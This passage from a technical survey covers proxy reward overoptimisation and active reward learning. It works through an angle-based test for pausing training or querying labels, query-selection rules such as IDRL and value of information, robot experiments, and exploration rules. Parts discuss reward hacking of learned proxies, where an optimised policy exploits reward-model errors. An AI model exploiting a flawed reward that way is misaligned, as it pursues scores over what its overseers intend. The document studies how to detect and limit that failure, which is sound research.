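2. Find the direction of steepest ascent for the current proxy.
3. If the slope ratio in that direction is no greater than sin θ, call the oracle, replace the proxy and the bound, and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise move in that direction until the path hits a face, and return to step 2.
5. Finish when no direction raises the proxy.

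The printed inner loop compares different quantities and does not recompute the direction after the proxy changes. The starting bound is also wrong about half the time, because a random proxy is equally likely to be more or less than 90° from the true reward.

At 90° the sine is 1, so the procedure always calls the oracle before taking its first step. This is reasonable because a randomly chosen proxy contains almost no information about the true reward. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of reward functions are nearly orthogonal.

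According to Proposition 6, the procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward. The argument is that no accepted step can lower the true reward, and that the polytope has finitely many faces. Once the proxy is close enough to the true reward, the two point in similar directions on every face, and no more calls are needed. The paper includes no experiments with the procedure.

The claim fails when two actions are exactly tied. If actions 1 and 2 are equally good, every valid bound allows either to be better, so any step between them fails the test and the algorithm keeps calling the oracle forever over a choice that makes no difference. A near-tie causes the same problem for a long time, though not forever. A practical version would need a tolerance below which it ignores the remaining uncertainty.

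In the second case the procedure finishes too early. Suppose the oracle returns the proxy (1, 0, 0) with a bound of 70°. Ascent then runs straight from the uniform policy to the corner of action 1, where no direction raises the proxy. The slope ratio is 1 all the way, so the test passes at every step. But if the true reward is (0.9, 1, 0), which lies 65° from the proxy, action 2 is the best. Training has then steadily improved the policy but ends with a regret of 0.1, and the optimiser has never queried the alternative. A final comparison of the finished policy with the other corners would catch this, because moving from action 1 to action 2 raises some rewards within 70° of the proxy and lowers others. Checking only the next step protects against making the policy worse along the way, but it can miss a better policy in a direction that never raises the proxy.

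The oracle also handles the hardest part of the problem, which is to choose the questions, interpret the answers and supply a bound that is always valid. Theorem 1 suggests what to ask about. When a step from policy A to policy B fails the test, A scores higher than B under some permitted reward, so a person could compare behaviour from the two policies.

### The policy with the best worst case

An optimiser that cannot ask can look for the policy whose return is highest under the least favourable permitted reward. Proposition 4 gives the objective. If all candidate rewards have the same projected length as the proxy, that policy maximises

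J_{R₁}(π) − tan(θ) · ‖MR₁‖ · ‖η⊥‖,

where η⊥ is the part of the projected occupancy measure at right angles to the projected proxy. The first term rewards progress along the proxy, and the second penalises movement sideways, where the permitted rewards disagree most. When θ is zero, the penalty disappears and ordinary optimisation remains. The worst-case return is a minimum of linear functions, so any local maximum within the polytope is also a global one.

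In the three-action example, this objective and the stopping rule agree. For any bound between 10.9° and 90°, the best worst-case policy is the edge point (0.56, 0.44, 0), and for a smaller bound it is the corner of action 1.

With more actions, the stopping point may not have the best worst-case return of any policy on the path, which contradicts part of Corollary 1. With four actions, proxy rewards of (1, 0.9, 0.4, 0) and a bound of 20°, the rule stops at (0.545, 0.455, 0, 0) because one permitted reward would fall if training continued. That reward is not the one under which the policy does worst, so the worst-case return keeps rising until about (0.56, 0.44, 0, 0). The difference is tiny here, and the guarantee that the true reward never falls still holds. But a step that lowers some permitted reward may improve the worst case, so a rule that halts at every such step can be stricter than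 worst-case reasoning requires.

### What caution cost in the experiments

The simulations behind the 19.3 per cent figure covered five kinds of small environment: plain grids, grids with a safe path, grids with a cliff the agent could slip off, trees of choices, and environments with random transitions. The largest had 512 states. For each environment, Karwowski and colleagues drew two random reward functions, called one the true reward, and made ten proxies by mixing in increasing amounts of the other. They then optimised each proxy at increasing strength. The exact path of steepest ascent is infeasible to compute in most environments, so they used two methods that approximate it.

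With the stopping rule the true reward never fell, but the rule gave up a lot of reward:

| Environment | Average true reward lost | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 42–44% |
| Grid with a safe path | 41% | 36–37% |
| Plain grid | 29–31% | 21–22% |
| Tree | 20–21% | 9–10% |
| Random transitions | 10% | 0.1% |

The ranges cover the two optimisation methods. Some runs lost all the reward they could have gained, while in others stopping early left the policy better off. Another 320 of the 30,400 runs gave no usable figure because of numerical errors.

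Losses this large follow from the design of the rule. In four out of five runs, the true reward would not have fallen even without stopping, so stopping could only do harm or make no difference. In the remaining runs, most falls were small. A line fitted to those runs suggests that stopping helped on average only if the fall exceeded about a fifth of the range of the true reward, though the line explained only 23 per cent of the variation. In further experiments on random environments, larger angles went with larger falls, but the correlation was only 0.29. Two proxies at the same angle can therefore do very different amounts of harm, and the rule has to treat both as the worst case.

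Proposition 5 gives only a loose upper bound on the regret at the stopping point, based on the size of the polytope and the distance already covered. In the three-action example with a true reward of (0.8, 1, 0), the bound is about 0.77, while the actual regret is 0.11.

When the test triggers queries, a false alarm leads to extra labelling instead of lost reward, and training can then resume. Whether this is better depends on how often the test triggers queries and how many labels are needed to pass it, and the experiments measured neither.

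The proxies were also artificial. They differed from the true reward by random amounts, whereas a learned reward model has systematic errors, such as a preference for long answers. Karwowski and colleagues presented their work on the forum LessWrong, where a commenter who had not yet read the paper praised the geometric insight but doubted that it was the full picture. The commenter also called the assumption of uniformly random reward functions extremely dubious. The theorem does not need that assumption, but the 19.3 per cent figure and the average losses depend on how the rewards were drawn, so they are weak evidence of how often the test would trigger in training an assistant.

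### Getting the bound from labels

The test depends on the bound θ. If the bound is too large, the optimiser stops or requests more data more often than necessary. If it is too small, the guarantee no longer holds, and Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that the result can then be as bad as optimising without any precaution. They could calculate the angle in their experiments because they knew the true reward, but in real training it has to be estimated from labels.

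*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives good reasons to measure error by an angle of this kind. It introduces a family of distances that includes this angle, and proves that a small distance is both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret when one reward replaces the other, up to constants that depend on the environment. In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments, one such distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the regret of the optimal policies, compared with 0.78 for an earlier measure.

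Estimating the distance from samples is harder. The same researchers tried it in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They compared the arm's reward with a version that differed only by potential shaping, so the true distance was 0. The estimate was about 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 2, equivalent to an angle of 53°. They suspect that the calculation turns all sampling noise into positive distance. The estimates still ranked the rewards correctly, which was enough for their purpose. But the angle test depends on the size of the distance. With a bound of 53°, it would reject any step with a slope ratio below 0.8, even if the proxy were perfect.

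A more direct way to set the bound is to draw many reward functions from a posterior, measure the angle between each one and the proxy, and choose a bound that covers, say, 95 per cent of them. Suppose the rewards in the three-action example have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The bound is then about 15°, so training pauses at the edge. Halving the errors usually takes about four times as many labels in total. The bound then drops to 7.5° and training resumes.

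This bound is only as reliable as the posterior. The ensembles that Eisenstein and colleagues studied shared errors that came from their common labels. Members that agree on a mistake lie at small angles to one another, so the estimated θ would be too small in the cases where a warning matters most. Karwowski and colleagues mention occasional expert checks as another way to estimate θ. These checks could reveal such an error if the experts judged more reliably than the people who supplied the labels.

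A single angle also combines uncertainty that affects the choice of action with uncertainty that doesn't. If we add 1,000 useless actions to the example, with proxy rewards spread evenly between −1 and 0, the choice between actions 1 and 2 stays the same, but the projected proxy becomes more than twelve times as long and the critical angle falls from 10.9° to 0.9°. Small errors about the useless actions can easily exceed that bound and halt training, even though the labels already determine which of actions 1 and 2 is better.

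A model that tracks its uncertainty in each direction avoids this problem. In the Bayesian linear model, let d be the average feature vector of the next policy minus that of the current one. The predicted gain from the step is θᵀd, where θ is now the vector of model weights, and the standard deviation of that gain is √(dᵀH⁻¹d). The optimiser can request labels whenever the predicted gain is less than, say, twice its standard deviation. This test keeps the logic of Theorem 1 but replaces the cone of permitted rewards with an ellipsoid, which is narrow in the directions that labels have covered. The useless actions then affect the test only to the extent that the step changes how often the policy takes them.

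### Larger environments and later work

The geometry is exact for a finite set of states and actions, but its quantities soon become hard to compute as the numbers of states and actions grow. The polytope can have up to |A|^|S| corners, and calculating M directly involves inverting a matrix with a row and a column for every state. Karwowski and colleagues designed a way to find the projection with less computation, by adjusting shaping functions until nothing more can be removed, but they did not implement it. Occupancy measures can be estimated by running the policy many times, but this takes computation and the estimates are noisy. The noise matters especially for small training steps, where the slope is one small difference divided by another.

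The problem of useless actions is much larger for an assistant that writes text. Each possible answer is an action, so the list of frequencies is extremely long. Most entries are for nonsense that no policy would produce, yet the plain angle gives each of them the same weight as a sensible answer.

Later research on fixed proxies has found more practical measures of how far a policy has moved. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) penalises changes in the occupancy measure relative to a base policy, and tests the penalty in five environments. Without a penalty, policies exploited the proxy in all five. In two of them, glucose monitoring and pandemic mitigation, penalties on the policy's action probabilities never raised the true reward above the base policy's. Occupancy penalties worked better overall but were harder to implement.

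One of the measures in that work is the χ² divergence, which divides each squared change in frequency by the frequency under the base policy. With this measure, the scores given to nonsense answers matter little as long as the policy does not start producing them. The cosine of the angle between two rewards is then their correlation on the base policy's behaviour, which labelled samples of that behaviour can help to estimate. A correlation of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of 37°. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) optimises for the worst case in a similar setting. To estimate occupancy, it counts visits where states and actions are discrete, and otherwise trains a discriminator, a network that estimates how much more often one policy visits a given state and action than another does.

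These methods make the pessimistic half of the scheme more feasible at scale, but they optimise against a fixed proxy. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studies language models trained in rounds, each of which collects preference labels, fits a reward model and optimises a policy against it. This updates the proxy, but new labels are collected whenever a round ends, whether or not the next policy change is in doubt. No one appears to have built a system that combines the two halves by estimating a bound from labels, running a test before each policy change and making a query when the test fails.

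## Choosing which question to ask and what an answer is worth

A test such as the angle test can show that more labels would help before the next policy update, but not which query to make. An optimiser can pick the query whose answer is most uncertain under its model, the one expected to reveal most about the reward function, or the one expected to reveal most about which policy is best. These rules often pick different queries, and none accounts for the cost of an answer. To weigh that cost, the optimiser has to express the answer's benefit in units of reward.

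### Uncertainty and information

Uncertainty sampling queries whatever the model is least certain about. When people rate single behaviours, it picks the behaviour whose reward has the largest variance. When they compare pairs, a common version picks the pair whose predicted label is closest to an even split. That version wastes labels on pairs already known to be tied, where no label will change the prediction.

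Mutual information avoids this mistake. It measures how much one quantity reveals about another on average, and here the two quantities are the label and the reward function. Let p be the probability of a label under one candidate reward function, and let H be the entropy, which measures in bits how unpredictable the label is. Then

I = H(average p) − average H(p),

where both averages run over the posterior. The first term covers all the unpredictability of the label, and the subtracted term is the part that comes from noise. In the earlier example, either A or B was better by 1. The average prediction is an even split, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each hypothesis alone predicts a split of 73 to 27, with an entropy of 0.84 bits. One label therefore provides 0.16 bits. For a known tie, both terms are 1 bit and the label provides nothing.

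Mutual information about the reward still counts every part of the reward function as worth learning, even parts that don't affect the policy.

### Learning which policy is best

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates wasted questions with a robot that collects food for a person. The robot does not know how much the person likes cherries, pears, apples or corn, but it can ask for ratings. It can make only four moves in a small grid, and because of the walls, only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither picks up the pear, so the choice depends on the apple and the corn. A rule that reduces uncertainty evenly would ask about all four foods, although two ratings are enough to choose the route.

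Their method, Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL), finds such queries as follows:

1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each one. This is Thompson sampling, and it produces a set of candidate policies that could plausibly be best.
2. Find the two candidates, π₁ and π₂, whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. Among the available queries, choose the one whose answer should reveal most about that difference.
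4. Update the posterior with the answer, and update the candidates from time to time.

The difference in return is Σ (η₁ − η₂)R, so the reward of any state that both policies visit equally often cancels. If the posterior is Gaussian, step 2 picks the pair with the largest variance in this difference, and step 3 picks the query that would leave the smallest variance. Suppose the ratings are exact and the rewards of the four foods are independent, each with a variance of 1. The difference in return between the routes then has a variance of 2. Rating the apple lowers it to 1 and then rating the corn lowers it to 0, whereas rating the cherry and the pear leaves it at 2.

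Lindner and colleagues also considered maximising information about which policy is best. This would require a probability distribution over all possible policies, which is infeasible in general. Distinguishing between two nearly equal policies would also count as much as distinguishing between two very different ones.

In all their experiments, a program answered the queries according to a hidden reward function. The clearest results come from a corridor in which a simulated robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. The program rated short clips of movement, and the researchers measured the regret of the policy after 20 queries:

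| Selection rule | Regret, swimming robot | Regret, four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Most information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Expected improvement on the best reward so far | 12.0 | 17.5 |
| IDRL, candidates updated once | 7.6 | 12 |
| IDRL, candidates updated 20 times | 2.4 | 2.2 |

The two rules that ignore the policy did no better than random selection. They spread their queries over the whole corridor, while IDRL started with clips near the robot's starting position and moved further along as the policy improved. IDRL produced a better policy, although its reward model was not necessarily more accurate overall. It ran for about 40 hours, compared with two to three for the other rules. Updating the candidates only once cut IDRL's running time to about 20 hours for the swimming robot and 10 for the other.

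The advantage was small in a driving simulator, where choosing queries for information about the reward worked almost as well. The researchers then combined IDRL with a neural reward model on eight standard simulated control tasks, using 1,400 comparisons per task. IDRL learned faster than the other rules on average, but on a few tasks it did worse than random selection. These runs collected comparisons on a fixed schedule, like the 2017 system of Christiano and colleagues, so IDRL did not control their timing.

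Ignoring harmless uncertainty has a drawback if the environment changes. If someone removes the wall that keeps the pear out of reach, the food-collecting robot will have no rating for the pear. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model trained this way may generalise poorly to other environments.

### The value of an answer

Suppose an assistant can use option A, which is certain to be worth 0.6, or option B, which is worth 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. B is worth 0.5 on average, so without more evidence the assistant should use A. If it could learn the value of B first, it would use B when B is worth 0.9 and A otherwise, for an average of

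0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75.

The answer therefore adds 0.15 per later use, so a query penalty of c is offset after c/0.15 uses. If c is 3, that takes 20 uses.

The assistant could also just try B. One trial loses 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 reward in expectation, and if the assistant learns the reward from it, a single later use more than makes up for the loss. But if nobody judges the result, the assistant loses the 0.1 and learns nothing.

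The same calculation shows where the selection rules go wrong. The table compares A with one alternative at a time, each of which has two equally likely values:

| Alternative | Possible values | Bits about the reward | Bits about the best option | Standard deviation of the gap to A | Gain per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 0.9 or 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.5 or 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
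| D | 0.61 or 0.59 | 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| E | 0.7 or −3.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.05 |

An exact answer about any of these gives one bit of information about the reward, but C can never beat A, and D hardly matters. IDRL handles both cases well, since C never becomes a candidate and the gap between D and A is tiny. But it would query E before B, even though an answer about B is worth three times as much. Most of the uncertainty about E is about how bad it might be, and the assistant would avoid E anyway.

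Computing the gain directly avoids this error, but it requires finding the best policy for each possible answer to each possible query. This is easy with two options but takes a great deal of computation when each policy needs hours of training. Lindner and colleagues tested an older rule that updates the policy for every potential answer to find the largest change, but it required too much computation to run on their larger tasks.

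### Why one label can seem worthless

The calculation above assumes an exact answer. Suppose instead that a person compares A and B, and their labels follow the Bradley–Terry formula on this scale. The person picks B 57 per cent of the time if B is worth 0.9 and 38 per cent of the time if it is worth 0.1. One label favouring B raises the probability that B is the better option from 0.5 to 0.60, and its expected value from 0.5 to 0.58. This is still below 0.6, so the assistant keeps using A. A label favouring A only strengthens that choice. Because no single label can change the decision, an assistant that values labels one at a time gives the first a value of zero and never requests it.

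Two consecutive labels for B raise its expected value to 0.66, so the assistant switches to B. A plan that requests a second label only when the first favours B uses 1.48 labels on average and gains 0.014 per later use. If each label costs c, the plan recovers its cost after about 106c uses, compared with 6.7c for an exact answer. Forty labels would provide about three quarters of the full gain of 0.15.

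*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies an agent that must choose at each step both an action and whether to query its reward. The agent receives the reward either way but sees it only if it queries, and each query incurs a query cost. Its goal is to maximise total reward minus total query cost. The paper begins with a bandit problem, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among K options with unknown average rewards. If each reward is either 0 or 1, an exact solution exists, but the computation over n rounds grows as n^(2K), which is prohibitive in practice.

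The usual exploration methods do not solve the problem either. Optimism and Thompson sampling choose actions that could be best, but paying to see a reward is always worse by c than taking the same action without paying. These methods therefore give no guidance on when to pay. Krueger and colleagues propose a heuristic that looks several queries ahead. The agent pays only if

c · m < α · (expected regret from committing now),

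where m estimates how many queries in a row it would take to change which option looks best, and α is a constant that the developers choose. In the example with A and B, m is 2, and committing to A for n more uses has an expected regret of 0.15n. With α = 1, the agent would pay whenever n exceeds about 13c. This is too eager here, because it compares the cost of two noisy labels with the benefit of an exact answer.

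In simulations with 10,000 rounds and query costs of 2 and 50, the heuristic never quite beat the best alternative, but it performed more consistently across the two costs. In a test with six options, the choice of α made little difference.

For bandits, the best strategy is to query for a while and then stop for good, because after a round without a query the agent knows no more than before and has fewer rounds left to use an answer. In policy optimisation, querying can become worthwhile again after a pause, because training can produce behaviour that nobody has judged.

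### Which rewards are worth paying to see

In tasks with several steps, some rewards cannot affect any decision. Every chess game begins from the same position, so every policy receives the same reward for that position. Krueger and colleagues built a test environment in which a long path ends in a fork. All policies pass through the states before the fork, so the agent should ideally query only the two states at the end. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) describes an opposite case, in which the fork comes early and the reward of every state affects the first decision, so the agent should query everywhere.

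To tell these cases apart, Krueger and colleagues estimate a value of information for each state and action. They compare the return of an agent that knows the reward there with that of an agent that doesn't, and set the number of queries to

k · (remaining episodes) · (value of information) / c,

where k controls how readily the agent queries. One version assumes that the rest of the agent's knowledge stays as it is. It can undervalue a reward that matters only in combination with others. Another version assumes that the agent already knows all the other rewards. Both use the value of knowing the reward exactly, so they overstate the benefit of a few noisy observations.

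The agent can learn how the environment works without paying for reward queries. It may therefore do best to explore first, find out where the paths divide, and only then query the reward. For example, a robot that first learns the layout of a room may avoid many unnecessary queries.

### Rewards that nobody can observe

A query cost assumes that the agent can always get an answer by incurring the cost. Parisi and colleagues dropped this assumption in 2024, when they introduced the monitored Markov decision process. It adds a monitor to the Markov decision process, the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning. The monitor has its own states and determines whether the agent sees the reward. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) gives the example of a supervisor who provides the rewards and then leaves. The agent no longer sees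 rewards, but its task has not changed, since the supervisor would still give the same ones if present.

Asking to see the reward can be one of the agent's actions. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), the agent can press a button to turn monitoring on, and it is penalised while monitoring is on. The best policy goes straight to the rightmost cell with monitoring off and collects the reward without seeing it. Monitoring is useful only while the agent is learning which cell is best. The monitor's state can also include practical limits, such as the charge in a measuring device or the location of an expert.

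The hardest cases involve rewards that the agent can never observe. In another example from *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, going right leads to a snake and going up to gold bars. Going left leads either to a snake or to a treasure chest worth more than the gold, but the agent can never observe which. An optimistic agent could choose left forever, because no observation would correct it. The paper recommends pessimism about such rewards, which leads the agent to the gold. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem hopeless if no reward is ever observable. Ordinary reinforcement learning is the special case in which the monitor always shows the reward.

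For an optimiser that collects labels, asking about a reward that no query can reveal is worth nothing, however much the uncertainty matters.

### A grasping robot that chose when to ask

One of the first systems to make this decision during training taught a robot hand to grasp a box. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) used a Gaussian process to predict an expert's numerical rating from the forces at the robot's fingertips. They preferred ratings to comparisons because a choice between two options conveys at most one bit, while people in psychological experiments could convey 1.6 to 3.9 bits about something that varies in one dimension.

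After each round of grasps, the system looked through all the outcomes so far for the one most likely to beat the best rated outcome. If the expert had already rated it, the system made no query. Otherwise it requested a rating only if

σ/√β > λ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the predicted reward, β the variance of the expert's rating noise and λ a threshold. An outcome that was uncertain but clearly bad attracted no query, unlike under plain uncertainty sampling. In a simulated reaching task, raising λ from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of queries and had a moderate effect on performance.

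The real robot made 150 grasps in each of three trials and learned a good grasp every time, using 6, 12 and 27 queries. In the trial with 27 queries, a thumb joint failed partway through and the robot had to find a new grip. The new outcomes were unlike the rated ones, so the system started requesting ratings again, a response that a fixed schedule of labels cannot provide. The researchers compared the learned reward with a hand-coded one, which taught the robot to lift the box but not to keep it upright. They did not test whether queries at random times would have worked as well.

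### Robot studies from 2025 and 2026

Queries are especially burdensome when a person has to experience the behaviour. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (Park and Collins, 2026) considers assistive robots whose users try a new control setting and compare it with the previous one. The system has to learn how each setting affects the user's body and which effects the user prefers. A comparison that was expected to be informative can therefore turn out uninformative if the setting doesn't produce the predicted effect.

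Their rule, boundary lookahead, predicts the effects and the user's label for each possible trial and simulates updating both models for each prediction. It then calculates how much the mutual information would fall over a set of other settings whose ranking against the current one is still unclear. The rule therefore favours a trial that would help to settle many comparisons over one that would settle only its own.

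Park and Collins tested the rule on 30 simulated users with eight kinds of bodily effect. To predict labels with 10 per cent error, boundary lookahead needed 413 queries, mutual information 563 and random selection 958. At two minutes per query, boundary lookahead takes almost 14 hours, about 18 fewer than random selection. About 50 queries were enough when the closest comparisons were left out of the test.

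The gain in accuracy did not always lead to a better policy. After 1,000 queries, boundary lookahead and mutual information produced about equally good settings for the original task. The researchers then restricted four of the eight control parameters, so the system had to find new settings using the reward it had learned, and boundary lookahead did better. Learning more about the reward than the current policy needs, which IDRL tries to avoid, can therefore help later. No one has used the system yet.

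Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, address the case where a robot's initial belief about the reward is wrong. For example, a person shows a robot how to carry a cup of coffee, keeping the cup away from a laptop but paying little attention to how close it gets to people. Fitting a posterior to these demonstrations may leave the robot confident that distance to people hardly matters. Mutual information is then a poor way to choose queries, because it is calculated from the same posterior, and the robot uses its early queries to correct the error.

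The researchers use an existing method to detect which features the demonstrations neglected. They assume nothing about the weights of those features, keep what the demonstrations showed about the well-taught features, and push the weights of irrelevant features towards zero. An ordinary mutual-information rule, unchanged, then directs queries to the neglected features. In simulation, the reward of the chosen behaviour was 13.0 per cent higher than with standard active learning after five queries and 11.3 per cent higher after ten, averaged over 20 combinations of task and neglected features. The largest gap was 30.8 per cent, after four queries in one combination. The method also beat a variant that aimed its queries at the same features but kept the faulty belief.

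Twelve people then answered ten queries per task, sometimes with a note naming the feature that the robot was unsure about. Both the corrected belief and the note significantly improved the learned reward, and the note made the queries easier to answer. But the researchers gave the system the correct list of neglected features, so the study did not test how errors in detecting them would affect the results. In simulations with one neglected feature, notes helped at first but later made the result worse, because people who attend to only one feature provide no evidence about how to balance it against the others.

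### When random selection does as well

Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2025), in *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared random queries with active selection, which asks about the actions whose optimality is most uncertain. Four simulated trainers of varying reliability judged whether actions were right or wrong, and the agents also received an ordinary reward from the environment. In a taxi game with many good routes, the two methods learned at almost the same speed, scoring 209.8 and 209.2. On an icy lake where the agent had to pass through several narrow gates, active selection scored 26.4 and random selection 19.1. In a simulation of insulin dosing for three virtual patients, active selection raised the share of time with healthy blood glucose from a range of 50 to 80 per cent to a range of 54 to 89 per cent.

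The researchers suggest that when many actions are acceptable, an agent can be very uncertain about which is best without losing much by choosing wrongly. Option D in the table is an example, since a full bit of information about the best option gains only 0.005 per use. On the icy lake, a wrong action at a gate can end the attempt, so the same uncertainty is far more harmful.

An easy task can make a sophisticated rule for requesting help look better than it is. In *Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muraleedharan and Anamika J H (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a cube. Their rule requests help when performance gets worse or stops improving, with a minimum wait between requests. The arm succeeded every time and used 13.2 per cent of the query budget, about half as much as when it requested help at every step. But it also succeeded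 every time when it requested help at random, using 12.6 per cent of the budget. Without any help, it succeeded 61 per cent of the time. The researchers attribute the tie to the simplicity of the task, in which help is about equally useful at many moments.

A progress-based rule also needs a trustworthy measure of progress. In this experiment the environment supplied one, and the helper provided corrected actions rather than judgements about the reward. During the kind of overoptimisation that Gao and colleagues observed, the proxy reward keeps rising, so a rule that measured progress by the proxy would trigger no queries.

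In other cases, such as the ensembles of Gleave and Irving, the selection rule fails because its estimate of uncertainty is poor. The rule can also fail with a proper posterior when there are many features. In simulations by Park and Collins, choosing queries by mutual information took fewer queries than random selection when there were few kinds of bodily effect, but more at the highest number they tested. They suspect that mutual information favours regions with few labels, where the candidate reward functions disagree only because they extrapolate differently.

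The set of available queries also matters, because even a perfect selection rule cannot select a clip of the behaviour in doubt if none is available. On the standard control tasks, IDRL usually did better when it could also choose clips produced by its candidate policies, but on one swimming task it did better without them. Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation between tasks came from which clips were available, and they suggest other ways of generating them.

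## Producing behaviour that is worth asking about

Once an assistant produces only formal answers, people can only compare one formal answer with another, so their labels cannot show whether they would prefer an informal one. An optimiser that learns the reward therefore has to influence which answers its policy produces as well as which answers people judge.

### How a policy stops producing alternatives

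Developers measure how varied a policy's behaviour is by its entropy, −Σ π(y|x) log π(y|x), which is high when many answers y to a question x are likely and zero when only one is possible. Training raises the probability of answers that scored well, so the policy produces other answers less often, and fewer of them get scored. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training language models, reports a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps.

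Developers usually counter this with strong KL penalties or by stopping early. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that collapse persists even when they tune these carefully, because it follows from maximising expected return. The feedback is easy to see in a policy that stores one adjustable score per answer. The average policy-gradient step changes the score of answer y by an amount proportional to

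π(y) · (r(y) − average reward).

An answer with probability 0.5 that beats the average by 0.1 gains 0.05. To gain as much, an answer with a probability of one in a million would have to beat the average by 50,000.

Falling entropy is harmless if the policy has found the best behaviour. *Long-MDR* (2026), which trains research agents, therefore diagnoses collapse only when entropy keeps falling after the reward has stopped rising. It then restarts training from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate and a stronger entropy bonus, an extra reward for keeping probability spread out. This diagnosis can come too late when the reward is learned, because the learned reward can keep rising after the policy has stopped producing the behaviour that would expose its error.

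Entropy bonuses also encourage every alternative equally, regardless of how uncertain its reward is. *SCOPE-RL* (2025) found that escaping collapse improves performance but that too much entropy hurts it. A rule that favours alternatives with uncertain rewards needs the posterior over the reward.

### Three behaviours and six rules

Suppose a policy can produce behaviours A, B and C, with estimated rewards of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.0. The posterior is normal and independent for each, with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 1.0. Write μ(a) for the estimate and σ(a) for the standard deviation. Three general rules from the bandit literature combine them in different ways:

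- Optimism chooses the behaviour with the highest upper confidence bound, μ(a) + kσ(a), where k sets how optimistic the rule is.
- Thompson sampling draws one reward function from the posterior and chooses the best behaviour under it. It therefore chooses each behaviour with the probability that this behaviour is the best.
- Information-directed sampling chooses probabilities π for the behaviours that minimise the information ratio, Δ(π)² / g(π). Here Δ is the expected regret of the next choice and g the expected information it provides about which behaviour is best.

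The table adds a greedy rule, which ignores uncertainty, and a rule that seeks nothing else.

| Rule | A | B | C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: estimate | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.0 | A |
| Optimism, k = 1: upper bound | 1.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 | B |
| Optimism, k = 2: upper bound | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | C |
| Uncertainty only: standard deviation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | C |
| Thompson sampling: chance of being best | 55% | 31% | 14% | Each at that rate |
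| Information-directed: ratio | 149 | 1.15 | 3.59 | B 95%, A 5% |

Optimism depends heavily on k, choosing A when k is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 1.6, and C when it is higher. Values of k that make a proof work can be far too large in practice. Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, simulated ten options with yes-or-no rewards over 1,000 rounds. Average regret was 130.7 for a standard optimistic rule, whose designers had chosen its bounds for theoretical analysis, and 18.0 for information-directed sampling. Thompson sampling and an optimistic rule based on posterior quantiles came closest to information-directed sampling.

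The last row uses a simplification that Russo and Van Roy propose for normally distributed rewards, which replaces g with the variance of a behaviour's expected reward across the possible identities of the best behaviour. A has an expected regret of 0.19 but provides almost no information (0.0002). C provides about three times as much information as B (0.39 against 0.13) but also has about three times the expected regret (1.19 against 0.39). Because the ratio squares the regret, B has the lowest ratio. Mixing in a little of A lowers it only in the third decimal place. Russo and Van Roy prove that some mixture of at most two options always achieves the minimum.

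### Informative behaviour that cannot be best

Optimism and Thompson sampling choose only behaviours that might be best, which can be wasteful. In one of Russo and Van Roy's examples, one of K options gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Another option gives at most 0.5, but its exact reward identifies the best option. Optimism and Thompson sampling never choose it and test the others one by one, so their regret grows in proportion to K. Information-directed sampling chooses it once and then chooses the best option.

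Their second example resembles reward learning more closely. Exactly one of d features has value, and an action can include several features by giving each an equal share. Testing features one at a time can take d rounds. Information-directed sampling tests half the remaining candidates in each round and finds the valuable one in log₂ d rounds, so 1,024 features take ten rounds.

This advantage depends on observing rewards exactly. The first action has 512 features, so its reward is either 0 or 1/512. If the reward is on the Bradley–Terry scale, people would prefer an answer that is better by 1/512 in only 50.05 per cent of comparisons, and telling the two cases apart would take a very large number of labels. An informative draft therefore has to isolate the open question and make the difference large enough for people to notice.

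### Optimism inside a policy-gradient optimiser

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used policy-gradient method that keeps each new policy close to the previous one. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Efficient Exploration in Policy Optimization*, developed an optimistic version, OPPO. For a task of L steps, each episode proceeds as follows:

1. In every state s, update the policy to π_new(a|s) ∝ π_old(a|s) · exp(αQ(s, a)). Q is the optimistic estimate of the total reward from taking action a and then following the policy, and α is the step size.
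2. Run the new policy for one episode and observe the reward function and the states it reaches.
3. Working backwards from the last step, set Q to the reward, plus the predicted value of the next state, plus a bonus. Cap the result at the largest total that the remaining steps could bring.

The bonus is

c √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ),

where φ is a vector of features for the state and action, Λ sums φφᵀ over past episodes and adds a multiple of the identity matrix, and c is a constant. This is the same expression as the uncertainty u in the Bayesian linear model, multiplied by c.

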